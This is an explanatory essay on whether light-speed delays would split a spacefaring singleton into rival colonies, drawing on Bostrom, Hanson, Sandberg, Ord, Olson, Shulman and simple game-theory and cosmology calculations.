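# Light-speed delay and the break-up of a spacefaring singleton into rival colonies

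## What a singleton is and why losing its rivals might weaken it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The term comes from writing on the long-term future of humanity, and it covers a world government, a dictatorship over the whole Earth, or a machine so capable that nobody could overrule it. If a singleton settled other stars, messages between its settlements would take years, or up to millions of years between galaxies, because nothing travels faster than light. Some writers conclude that the settlements would come to want different things and end up as rivals. Others answer that the founders could prevent this by fixing the settlers' goals before departure, sending an enforcer with every ship, or restricting who leaves. It is also unclear whether a break-up would be bad, because a singleton has no competitors and competition may help keep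 large organisations in working order.

### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. By his definition, a singleton's top agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

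Whether a power counts as a singleton depends partly on distance. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach. (Here, a colony is a star system or galaxy where people, machines or copies sent out by the singleton have settled.) Yet many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. Spreading out could therefore end a singleton's position in two ways. If its colonies become independent and stay within reach, they are rivals and there is no longer a singleton. If they pass out of contact, there may be several singletons, each without rivals in its own region.

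The "agency" can contain many independent minds, including human ones, as Bostrom (1998) explained in a mailing-list post titled *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*. He wrote that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind" and meant something closer to efficiency on a global scale. His example of a case that would not qualify was the economist Robin Hanson's model of a race to colonize space, in which competing settlers use up the resources they are racing for. He left open what the efficiency should serve, but one goal he mentioned was to let humans and their successors pursue their own ends without coercion. The EA Forum entry on the term gives a looser version of the idea, in which humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

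The concept is broad enough that Bostrom counts a world in which all advanced cultures have converged on the same basic values, with or without a government. He also counts a moral code that spreads because its followers favor one another, so outsiders gain by joining. Neither needs a capital to send orders across interstellar distances. The code does need monitoring and enforcement, however, and a colony several light-years away is hard to monitor.

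In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. They could stop arms races and prevent a wasteful race to colonize space. They could also block evolutionary paths to terrible outcomes by deliberately changing which traits succeed in the population. Suppressing competition is thus a large part of a singleton's purpose, but the resulting lack of rivals is also what might weaken it.

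### Competition within groups and between them

The argument that losing its rivals might weaken a singleton starts from a distinction in evolutionary biology between within-group and between-group competition. Within-group competition means differences in success among the members of one group, which can favour members who exploit the rest. In a company, for example, an employee who takes credit for colleagues' work and hides his own mistakes may win promotion over more honest people. But a company full of employees like him will tend to lose customers to a company whose staff help each other. This is between-group competition, meaning differences in survival or growth among whole groups, which can favour groups whose members cooperate. The two pressures act on the same people and often push in opposite directions.

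Darwin wrote in 1871 that a high standard of morality gives a man little or no advantage over others of his own tribe but gives the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. The biologists David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson built on that passage. Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* quotes their rule of thumb: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." Their 2008 paper, *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, treats the total change in a population as the sum of the changes caused by selection within groups and selection between groups.

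A 2004 computer simulation illustrates the two arrows. Consumers live on a grid and feed on a resource that can run out. Those that breed at the maximum rate outcompete their neighbours, but they tend to exhaust the local resource and die out. More restrained consumers lose locally but persist in the population as a whole, because the grid breaks up into patches with different histories.

Researchers have long disagreed about how often this matters in nature. George Williams accepted the logic in 1966 but argued that selection between groups is almost always too weak to overcome selection within them, and most biologists agreed with him. Wilson and Wilson think later models and evidence have overturned his conclusion. The psychologist Steven Pinker disagrees with them, and in his Edge essay *The False Allure of Group Selection* he disputes that the theory explains human morality.

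The more modest claim that matters for a singleton is that groups hold together partly because badly run groups lose to better run ones. Bostrom lists several ways this happens among states. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign technology also spreads into it, and its reformers can point to more flourishing societies as examples. Several of these mechanisms work without any state dying or reproducing, so even someone who agrees with Williams about the biology can accept them.

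The pressure from rivals may not be very strong, though. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats bankruptcy as the outer check on firms that run internally by command. This check is hard to fool, but it is slow and crude because a firm makes millions or billions of decisions and the only feedback is whether it eventually goes under. Branwen adds that corporations vary and undergo selection but cannot copy themselves, so the best-run firm does not fill the economy with copies of itself, and large differences in efficiency persist for years. Branwen also says that cultures rarely die out. If rivals exert only this much discipline, a singleton without them may lose less than the rule of thumb suggests.

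### A group with no rivals

However strong the pressure from rivals is, a singleton lacks it. Bostrom writes that the protective mechanisms that operate among states would not operate in a bad singleton, and that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. The LessWrong post *Singleton* asks whether Britain would have become more democratic in the 19th century without revolutionary France across the Channel, and whether the Eastern bloc regimes would have collapsed if their populations had had nowhere to flee to. It suggests isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan as test cases but concedes that none fits well, because there has been no large, isolated and recent democracy to study.

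In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that as the threat of outside competition weakens, politics turns more freely to internal conflict and rent seeking, which is the pursuit of wealth through political favour instead of production. He then asks whether a world government would also "rot", meaning gradually lose the ability to change. His examples include large software systems, which accumulate tangled dependencies until their owners replace them, and legal codes, which become tangled in the same way. He also notes that older firms grow more slowly than young ones and that empires rise and fall. He later cited a 2023 survival analysis of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues as evidence that ancient states decayed with time.

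The analogies are suggestive, but most of those states and firms had rivals while they were decaying. They show that competition does not prevent decay in any one organisation. It does supply a replacement, which a singleton would lack. Hanson leaves open the main question of whether a world government would resemble a whole industry, which keeps innovating while its firms come and go, or a single ageing firm. He wonders whether keeping the government simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

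Biologists have argued over a similar puzzle about Earth. The Gaia hypothesis, in the strong form associated with James Lovelock, holds that life on Earth evolved to keep the planet habitable. Richard Dawkins objected in 1982 that natural selection could produce this kind of regulation only if there were many planets, most of them dead because regulation had failed, and the successful ones spread copies of their life to others. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, Doolittle replies that separate branches of early life on Earth were the competitors, and that selection can work through differences in how long things last as well as through reproduction. An entity that by chance acquires a trait that delays its extinction has more time to acquire another.

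The reply applies only partly to a singleton. A singleton could keep its own members competing, and Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain an internal ecology of different societies. But Doolittle's selection by persistence starts with many entities, of which a few remain. There is only one singleton, so if it happens to lack the traits that would make it last, no other can carry on.

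Some writers conclude instead that losing its rivals could make a singleton more durable. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), argues that a totalitarian state's survival depends on its succession. As long as freer states exist, it must expose its future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. Without rivals it no longer faces this dilemma, which is why Caplan regards movement toward world government as the great political danger. Bostrom also thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. Hanson is mainly concerned with how well an organisation works, and Caplan with how long it lasts. Both can be right, because a singleton confined to one planet could govern badly and still last a very long time.

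### The fragmentation argument

Settling other stars makes it less certain that a singleton would last. The argument that it would break up has five premises, each of which can be examined separately.

1. *Settlement puts the parts of the singleton far apart.* Once colonies exist around other stars this is plain geography. The only way to escape it is to restrict departure, so the question is whether a singleton could do that and whether the price would be acceptable.
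2. *Delay prevents the parts from making joint decisions.* This turns on how long messages take compared with how quickly decisions arise, and on how much one agent can control without waiting for answers.
3. *Parts that decide separately drift.* Value drift is a change in what an agent or institution pursues that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Does isolation produce it reliably? And could value locking, which fixes a set of goals so that all later copies and successors keep pursuing them, prevent it even in colonies that go on learning?
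4. *Drifted parts have conflicting interests.* They might not, if every probe carried an enforcer that made aggression unprofitable for colonies of any outlook. Here the thing to examine is whether such enforcement would hold.
5. *Parts with conflicting interests compete.* Colonies may want incompatible things and still find that fighting across light-years costs more than it could win. What needs testing is whether separated colonies would fight, or compete in any other way.

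If all five hold, a singleton that settles the stars turns into a set of rival colonies.

Bostrom's broad definition makes two of the steps less certain. A singleton that consists of shared values or a self-enforcing code has little need of joint decisions, so the second premise could be true of it without weakening it much. A singleton can also contain agents with disparate goals, as a liberal state does, so the drift in the third premise would break it up only if it reached whatever holds the order together at the top. Colonies could develop different tastes in music, or even different religions, without that happening.

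People who accept the conclusion can put it to opposite uses. Those who want a singleton because it coordinates see fragmentation as the threat, since it would bring back arms races, now between star systems, and the race for resources. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how selection among competing colonizers could favour those that spend almost everything on colonizing faster, leaving little for lives worth living.

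Those who share Hanson's fear of rot might see the same break-up as a remedy, since a badly run colony would again have neighbours that could outdo it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he fears that a world government might decide to prevent colonization of the universe. A government worried about its own unity would have a motive to do so.

If the colonies stop obeying, the singleton has lost its unity. For rivalry to do the colonies any good, they must also be near enough to affect each other, and the badly run ones must shrink, fail or imitate the others. The Price equation, which divides change in a population into a part within groups and a part between them, is one way to check whether that would happen. Long delays make drift more likely but also weaken rivalry. If there are alien civilizations within reach, they would be rivals even if the colonies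 never separated.

### Coherence without rivals

All of this assumes that a singleton needs outside pressure to stay unified. *Intelligence or evolution*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes between things turning out as they do because someone capable wanted them that way and because selective forces favoured them. The worry about missing rivals relies on the second explanation. An agent designed to be coherent might stay coherent without rivals because someone capable wanted it to.

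Shulman describes how this could work with whole brain emulations, which are software models detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. An operator saves one emulation whose loyalties have passed exhaustive testing and runs as many copies as the work requires. Each copy is deleted after a short period and replaced with a fresh one from the same saved state, so none lives long enough for its experiences to change its values. Shulman thinks billions of such copies could staff a uniform bureaucracy, army and police force, with one official for every other resident if necessary. Rivals play no part in keeping the copies loyal, although earlier in his account, competition between emulations in the market and between nations favours lineages willing to live this way.

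A copy that goes back to its saved state loses what it has learned since, unless someone saves a new state and tests it again. Shulman does not assume that the method would work at any distance, since he expects emulations to try to form a singleton "before dispersal in space rendered this infeasible".

One participant in *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues more generally that a lone AI could apply a great deal of error correction to itself, checking its own state and repairing whatever had changed. The participant is confident of this because the AI would be far more powerful than anything around it and there would be exactly one version of it. Both might well be true on a single planet. But an AI that sends a copy of itself to another star is no longer the only version, and it cannot know whether the copy still matches until its signals have travelled there and back.

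## How light-speed delay limits one agent's control

The farther a singleton is from a copy or colony, the longer it waits for an answer. According to the magazine Lightspeed, Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is about 4.24 light-years away, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.52 million light-years away. The other delays follow from standard astronomical distances.

| Distance | One-way delay | Round trip | Round trip as felt by a mind running 1,000 times faster |
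|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 days to a month |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 4.24 years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 200 million years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

The last column matters because software minds could run much faster than human brains. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, pointed out that the faster a system works, the longer its internal delays seem from the inside. To a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, the 8.5-year wait for a reply from Proxima Centauri would feel like 8,500 years, which is longer than recorded history.

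Enforcing an order takes longer than learning that someone has broken it. If a colony at Proxima Centauri revolted against its founders, Earth would find out 4.24 years later, and ships travelling at half the speed of light would need another 8.5 years to get there. The colony would have nearly 13 years to prepare, or nearly 13,000 years of thinking time at the thousandfold speed. Anything that could stop the revolt sooner would have to be in the colony already. For settlements on opposite edges of the galaxy, the total delay would be 300,000 years.

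### How large a single mind can be

If a singleton had to be one tightly connected mind, delay would confine it to a very small region. Sandberg measures the problem with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time)

S is the number of processing steps that one part of a system completes in the time a signal takes to arrive from the other end. It equals the system's length divided by the signal speed, then divided by the time one step takes. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and a neuron's cycle takes about a thousandth of a second, so S is about 1.

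Larger or faster systems have much higher ratios. Sandberg imagines a computer made of structures orbiting a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Signals between its distant parts take 660 seconds on average, and its components switch in about a trillionth of a second, so its ratio, S, is roughly 670 trillion. He also imagines a 100-kilometre ball of extremely dense matter with components so fast that its ratio is more than 400,000 times higher. Delay can therefore divide a compact mind more than one that surrounds a star.

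A human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second, so Sandberg estimates that a human-like software mind running at normal speed could extend at most 30,000 kilometres before delays forced it to slow down. That is more than twice the width of the Earth but less than a tenth of the distance to the Moon. If the mind ran a thousand times faster, the limit would shrink to 30 kilometres.

A mind can be larger if it thinks more slowly. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considers a system in which any part must be able to question any other and get an answer within one processing step. The system's radius can be at most a quarter of the distance light travels in that step, so a mind that filled the Milky Way would need about 200,000 years per step.

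Sandberg also describes a looser kind of unity. In the brain, low-level systems handle much of perception and movement on their own, and slower high-level systems step in when necessary. The conscious mind credits itself with actions that the lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before it became aware of them. He conjectures that a much larger mind could add more such levels and still experience itself as one. A civilization could work similarly. Its members might think so fast that the outside universe seemed frozen to them, while the civilization as a whole made decisions slowly enough that the universe seemed to move at a convenient speed.

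A singleton needs only this looser unity, and perhaps less, since Bostrom's definition does not require a single mind. Its top agency could give every colony the same standing rules and leave daily decisions to local governments. It would decide only questions that can wait, such as who may settle a region that no ship will reach for a million years.

The difficulty is that a colony's government might drift away from its original aims and arm itself before any correction from the centre arrived. The comparison with a brain is weakest here because a colony, unlike the neurons that control a reflex, may have everything it needs to break away and live without the centre. Delay is compatible with unity if the local governments stay loyal, but the two sides disagree about whether they would.

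A singleton could instead make all its members think slowly, so that the delays felt short. But it would need a local enforcer for this speed limit. If a colony at Proxima Centauri secretly ran a thousand times faster than the rules allowed, it would have more than 4,000 subjective years before Earth could see any sign of it.

### Conversations in an expanding universe

Within a galaxy, any message can eventually get a reply. Between distant galaxies this may be impossible, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. The gap widens while a signal crosses it, and a signal sent now will never reach anything beyond a certain distance, called the causal horizon. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls the region inside this horizon the affectable universe. It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, and it contains about 20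 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those observable today.

In 2022 Jay Olson, who studies civilizations that expand between galaxies, calculated how much of such a civilization could stay in touch with its home galaxy. He used comoving distance, which factors out the expansion of space by measuring distances at today's scale. Light covers less comoving distance each year as the universe ages, and a ray that leaves home now will never cover more than about 16.6 billion light-years. This limit, R_max, is almost the same as Ord's figure, and every later journey and message must fit within it.

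1. A ship that keeps up a constant fraction v of the speed of light covers v times as much distance as light does in the same time. While it travels a distance R, light could travel R/v, so the voyage uses up R/v of the budget.
2. A message from the new colony to home has to cover the distance R at the speed of light, so it uses up R. A reply uses up another R, and so does each further message that waits for the one before.
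3. Let R_n be the greatest distance at which a colony can exchange n successive messages with home. The voyage and the messages together use up the whole budget, so R_n/v + nR_n = R_max. Solving for the distance gives R_n = vR_max/(1 + vn).
4. If n is zero, the formula gives the edge of settlement, vR_max. The distance R_n is 1/(1 + vn) times this. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of the final volume within R_n is 1/(1 + vn)^3.

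Olson calls n the degree of conversation. It counts a message only if the sender waited for an answer to the last one, since either side could send any number of messages in between. The first step also assumes that the ships maintain their average speed. Ord notes that the expansion of space slows a coasting ship, so settlers would need continuous thrust or many shorter trips, accelerating again at the start of each.

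If ships travel at half the speed of light, settlement extends 8.3 billion light-years from home. Only colonies within about 5.5 billion light-years, which make up about 30% of the volume, can send a message that reaches home, so colonies in the other 70% can never tell their founders that they have arrived. Colonies within 4.15 billion light-years, or 12.5% of the volume, can also get a reply.

| Ship speed | Edge of settlement (billion light-years) | Share of volume that can signal home | Share that can also get a reply |
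|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.7 | 75% | 58% |
| 0.26c | 4.3 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5c | 8.3 | 30% | 12.5% |
| close to c | 16.6 | 12.5% | 4% |

The threshold of 0.26c, where c is the speed of light, comes from setting the share for one message, 1/(1 + v)^3, equal to one half. Above that speed, most of the settled volume cannot signal home. As the speed approaches c, the share that cannot signal home approaches 7/8.

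Ord reaches the same outer boundary by calculating that a traveller at light speed could go at most half the radius of the affectable universe and still return. *Basic geometric and kinematic features of the Standard Cosmological Model* (2017) gives a maximum signal distance of about 5 gigaparsecs, or 16.3 billion light-years. It also halves this distance for signals that need a reply, because the reply has to travel back.

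Slower ships leave a larger share of the colonies in touch with home, but only because those ships reach less space. At a tenth of the speed of light, the settled volume is less than a hundredth of the volume settled at half the speed of light. The region that can signal home grows with ship speed, from a radius of about 1.5 billion light-years at 0.1c to 8.3 billion near the speed of light. A singleton that sends faster ships therefore keeps in touch with more galaxies, but it also adds an outer shell of colonies that it cannot supervise.

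Colonies in nearby galaxies would have far more time to communicate. By Olson's figures, the nearest galaxy that is not gravitationally bound to the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 successive messages with it. The formula implies that this galaxy is about 6 million light-years away. Ord similarly expects hundreds of round trips between neighbouring groups of galaxies before they lose contact. About 330 one-way messages could pass between the Milky Way and the Virgo cluster, which is about 50 million light-years away, if the settlers travelled there at half the speed of light.

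The messages would come further and further apart. Ord estimates that about 80% of the galaxies now within reach will be out of reach in 10 billion years. By then, the radius of the affectable universe will therefore have shrunk by about two-fifths, and neighbours who started talking now would have used up about two-fifths of their messages. The rest would be spread over a much longer period.

### Bound galaxies and the era of isolation

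Galaxies bound by gravity stay together even as space expands. Ord compares them to two weights on a rubber sheet, joined by a spring strong enough to keep them the same distance apart as the sheet stretches. The Milky Way and Andromeda belong to a bound collection of 55 galaxies called the Local Group. A message to Andromeda takes 2.5 million years, but the horizon will never cut Andromeda off, and the two galaxies will eventually merge.

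The largest bound structures are clusters of galaxies with radii of about 10 million light-years, so a signal takes about 20 million years to cross one. Communication within a singleton confined to such a cluster would be very slow but would always remain possible.

Galaxy groups will eventually lose contact with one another. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years even light will be unable to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbour, and that other groups will become isolated at roughly the same time. Earlier calculations he cites give 100 billion and 175 billion years, and Centauri Dreams' *Autumn Among the Galaxy Clusters* (2024) reports physicist Dan Hooper's estimate of about 100 billion.

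Ord calls the time before this break the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. Before the break, a civilization would have to coordinate its outposts and keep their goals compatible, and a destructive ideology or a war in one place could still spread to others. Once the groups were isolated, a disaster in one could no longer reach another, which Ord suggests might allow each outpost much more freedom in how it runs itself.

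Most of what the civilization does could happen after the break. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation as it can today, although he warns that other limits, such as unreliable hardware at such low temperatures, may apply first. If he is right, the founders would have to influence most of their colonies' future before losing the power to correct it. Ord therefore lists setting the outposts off in a good direction as one of the tasks of the era of connection.

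The founders would have plenty of time to prepare. About three galaxies a year pass out of reach, but waiting a million years to depart would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable total. They could also try to bring distant resources within reach of one government. Centauri Dreams' *cosmic engineering and the movement of stars* (2018) describes proposals to move stars in response to the coming isolation. Ord's generous upper limit on the matter a civilization could gather into one bound place is about 2 billion galaxies' worth, since it cannot fetch anything from beyond half the radius of the affectable universe.

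### When control and contact end together

Once a colony crosses the horizon beyond which new orders from home cannot reach it, nothing it sends from then on can reach home either, whether a report or a weapon. The two can then no longer be rivals, although orders already on their way may still arrive. A colony that kept watching the home galaxy would see events there appear to slow down, and it would never see past a certain date in that galaxy's history.

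Colonies that have lost touch with home may still be in touch with each other, because each galaxy's horizon is centred on that galaxy. Ord describes chains of places in which each can affect the next, although the first and last share no future. Two neighbouring colonies far from home could still compete, or even fight, until the era of isolation separated them as well. The founders could neither intervene nor learn the result.

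These cosmic limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Ord thinks the results would be roughly similar if the density varied but the expansion kept accelerating, and very different if the acceleration stopped. *ΛCDM* (2025), named after the standard cosmological model, describes measurements by the DESI Collaboration that cast some doubt on this assumption. DESI measured distances using more than 20 million galaxies. Combined with other data, the measurements gave three to four sigma evidence that dark energy varies, short of the five sigma physicists usually require for a discovery. *ΛCDM* also cautions that the formula DESI fitted to the data has shortcomings and predicts surprising behaviour in the future.

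Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, consider the evidence for decaying dark energy compelling. In one model, they found a 93.8% preference for a future transition that might eventually make the universe collapse. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, galaxies that Ord and Olson expect to lose contact might remain within reach of one another. Delays within the Milky Way would stay the same, since they depend only on its size and the speed of light.

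## The case that distant colonies will drift apart

*Far Coordination*, a post on the EA Forum, claims that civilizations unable to coordinate across vast distances would necessarily splinter. Delay does not by itself make a colony disloyal, just as two chess players who exchange moves by post can keep to the same rules for decades. To defend a claim that strong, one has to explain how delay would turn a loyal colony into one with other aims. Four things might cause this: colonies learn different things, they have to act before orders arrive, the centre cannot punish them in time, and even perfect copies may each want resources for themselves, in which case their interests conflict from the day they part.

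### Learning different things

Colonists have to learn to live with a star, planets and neighbours that differ from those at home. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), a reply to Shulman's paper on emulations, Hanson argues that when the parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may evolve independently too. He doubts that anyone can easily separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. Suppose the founders told a colony to protect persons. After ten thousand years of creating new kinds of minds, the colony would disagree with home about which ones count as persons, and this could happen without any copying errors.

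A colony may also disagree with home even if their goals are identical. If both want to settle as many galaxies as possible, but only the colony has discovered that interstellar dust wrecks fast ships, they will build different fleets. Disputes like this should end once both sides have the same evidence. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* expects shared knowledge to hold a civilization together, because light travels fast and information is easy to send. Settled regions would do research and beam the results to the frontier, and the settlers would report back what they found.

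Sharing knowledge works less well for fast minds, to which even the delay to Proxima Centauri could feel like thousands of years. Evidence that would have changed a colony's plans might arrive long after it had acted on them. Someone replying in the thread defends Hanson by saying that "independently" means only that nobody can predict one part perfectly from the others. The commenter answers that this is a very demanding test, since nobody can predict one of their own cells perfectly either. The commenter seems right, because small differences need not matter. Neither side offers evidence on the harder question of whether differences accumulate or contact keeps reducing them.

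Who the settlers are may also affect how far colonies drift from home. In an essay on Centauri Dreams, J. N. Nielsen expects the first people to leave for other stars to be those who feel alienated from the civilization they were born into. Their colonies would then differ from home from the start. Faster ships from home would eventually overtake them, and Nielsen leaves open whether the early settlers would be unrecognizable by then. He expects later and larger groups to diverge less, because they would bring their familiar civilization with them. He also welcomes some divergence, since colonies that guard against disasters in different ways are less likely to all fail together. A singleton that selected or built its settlers could avoid sending alienated ones, but those it sent would still have to learn about their new home.

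### Acting before orders arrive

Once facts change faster than instructions can arrive, "jurisdiction begins to decay with distance", according to The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*. Even on Mars, a crew with an air leak cannot wait for advice from Earth. Around another star, an order could be years out of date on arrival, so sensible founders would let the colony set aside orders that no longer fit the facts. But the home government would then struggle to tell a colony that used this freedom well from one that had stopped obeying, because both would report that circumstances had changed. The essay predicts many centres of authority held together by shared technical standards, rather than chaos, but warns that systems unable to work with each other would drift apart.

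The astrobiologist Jacob Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, sets out three hard constraints that any government in space would have to meet:

- *Technical capability.* It must be able to build and run the infrastructure that keeps people alive.
- *Political feasibility.* There must be a plausible path to it from present-day politics.
- *Long-term sustainability.* It must keep consumption within what the life-support systems can provide.

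Supply ships could reach a settlement on Mars about every 26 months, but an interstellar mission would have to be self-sufficient and pass on its skills and management from one generation to the next. Self-sufficiency helps the case for break-up, because a government that cannot withhold air or spare parts has lost an easy way to put pressure on a colony. Haqq-Misra makes only a cautious claim about delay itself, which is that it "may inevitably require some degree of autonomy". A ship whose crew decided when to make repairs would have some degree of autonomy.

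States would have legal authority over colonies too distant for them to control. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states keep jurisdiction over the objects and people they launch and must continuously supervise their private missions. They must also open their installations to visits from other states, which Haqq-Misra thinks may be infeasible around another star. As a working hypothesis, he also expects states to resist giving up sovereignty to any new interstellar authority. He notes that no state able to launch spacecraft has ratified the Moon Agreement of 1979, and that the United States and others have stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it created a new authority over the seabed. This resistance would mainly make it harder to form a singleton, and a singleton that already existed would have overcome it.

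Kevin Kohler's essay *Cosmic Anarchy and Its Consequences* goes much further. The EA Forum post *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* relies on Kohler for the claim that no government in the Solar System could effectively rule colonies beyond the closest handful of stars for long. The post calls his case powerful but not completely conclusive.

Sending a question to Proxima Centauri and getting an answer would take 8.5 years, about two presidential terms. For Tau Ceti, which is 12 light-years away, it would take about 24 years, or roughly a generation. Kohler's limit of a handful of stars is therefore plausible for a government of human beings. No law of physics sets that limit, though, and an agent that could decide slowly without harm might govern much further out.

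One reader of the post objected that founders might lock in a colony's values permanently. Fixed values would not be a government, but they could make one unnecessary, and the post's author agreed that they would make settlement more attractive. The post also mentions that the values of a government's own successors may drift. A colony that stayed faithful to its founders could then disagree with a home government whose values had changed.

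### Punishing too late

If the inhabitants of one galaxy conquered another, nearby galaxies might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) uses this example to argue that no intergalactic order can rely on observing and punishing crimes from afar. Each neighbour would also prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the fighting to others. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about alien life and government, quotes a science fiction writer's further objection that a punitive expedition would punish the offenders' grandchildren. This objection would not apply if the offenders were software minds still running when the fleet arrived.

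A milder punishment is to stop cooperating with a cheat. Forethought describes a hypothetical bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will devote some of his resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy will run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for about two million years, and he will keep his side of the bargain until then.

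A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose each of them pays a cost *c* every year to give the other a benefit *b*, and each discounts the future at a rate *r* per year. If Andy stops paying, he saves *c* every year from then on. He goes on receiving *b* until the news reaches Earl after a delay of *T* years, and then loses it for good. Honesty is the better policy for Andy only if

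b × e^(−rT) > c

The term e^(−rT) is the weight Andy gives today to an event *T* years from now. If the benefit is twice the cost, the condition becomes rT < 0.69. Partners on Earth and at Proxima Centauri could discount the future by up to 16% a year and still keep the bargain. Earl and Andy would have to discount it by less than about 0.00003% a year, including the risk that one of them ceases to exist.

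Forethought's pessimism therefore looks justified for parties in different galaxies, unless they are extraordinarily patient and durable, but less justified for parties at neighbouring stars. The model also assumes that the news arrives, but Earl might never find out, because computers running hedonium might look the same from a distance as computers running copies of him.

Weak punishment removes a possible restraint on colonies that have already drifted, but it does not give them a reason to rebel. With enough colonies, some will probably drift. Forethought considers this a statistical inevitability across billions of galaxies with millions of inhabited systems each. If a billion galaxies each had a million inhabited systems, and each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going badly wrong, about a thousand systems would.

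### Exact copies with conflicting interests

Suppose a probe makes an exact copy of itself, and the two, A and B, settle at different stars. Both have the goal "get as much energy as possible for me", but "me" refers to A in A's goal and to B in B's.

An unclaimed star worth 100 units of energy lies halfway between the two copies. Each copy can send a slow ship that uses little energy and share the star, or use 30 units to send a fast ship and try to take all of it. If both send fast ships, the ships arrive together and the copies split the star.

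| | B shares | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 70 |
| **A races** | A gets 70, B gets 0 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

If B shares, A gets 70 by racing and 50 by sharing. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and nothing by sharing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by sharing. If they had instead wanted to maximize the total energy available, no matter who held it, both would have shared, because the total is 100 when both share, 70 when one does and 40 when neither does.

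A and B might still share because they are exact copies. Each could expect the other to reach the same decision, so the likely outcomes are 50 each if both share or 20 each if both race. Some decision theorists think this is a good reason to share. Others object that A should still race because its choice cannot cause B's. Even if the first group is right, the reason weakens as the copies diverge. If *q* is the probability that B chooses whatever A chooses, sharing is worth 50q to A and racing is worth 20q + 70(1 − q), so sharing is better only if *q* is above 0.7. After a thousand years of learning different things, the copies might no longer be that predictable to each other.

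A founder could prevent the problem by giving the copies a different goal. Shulman points out that someone who cares equally about two future copies will usually want them to care equally about each other. Some people might readily care about their copies this way. He cites a 2009 survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But as he notes, the survey asked about a person's successor, and a copy that exists at the same time is more like a sibling. Someone might think of the copy bound for Proxima Centauri as their own future, then regard it as somebody else once both were awake.

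Self-concern is a more serious cause of conflict for human emulations, which would inherit it from humans, than for software designed without it. Unselfish copies could still come to distrust each other. After centuries apart, each copy would know its own values but could only guess at the other's. If one suspected that the other's values had drifted, it might want a contested star for itself, for the sake of the goal they used to share.

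### Shulman and Hanson on superorganisms

Shulman gives reasons to expect that large groups of copies would hold together. He calls a group of emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Replacing short-lived copies with new ones from a saved state would keep them loyal. It would also make them productive if an employer saved that state when the emulation was most alert. He thinks this might increase output severalfold, enough for superorganisms to drive self-concerned emulations out of the market.

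Superorganisms might also win wars. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attackers. Self-concerned individuals would regard this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the dead from saved copies. In a seminar talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument from emulations to intelligent software in general.

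Hanson thinks shared values help creatures coordinate, but doubts they help very much, since creatures with identical values can still coordinate poorly. He also thinks shared values take a lot of effort to maintain, because somebody has to detect and remove every divergence. He observes that values in nature and in human organisations are more unified on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. He thinks emulations could get most of the gains Shulman describes with less effort through property rights, contracts and trade.

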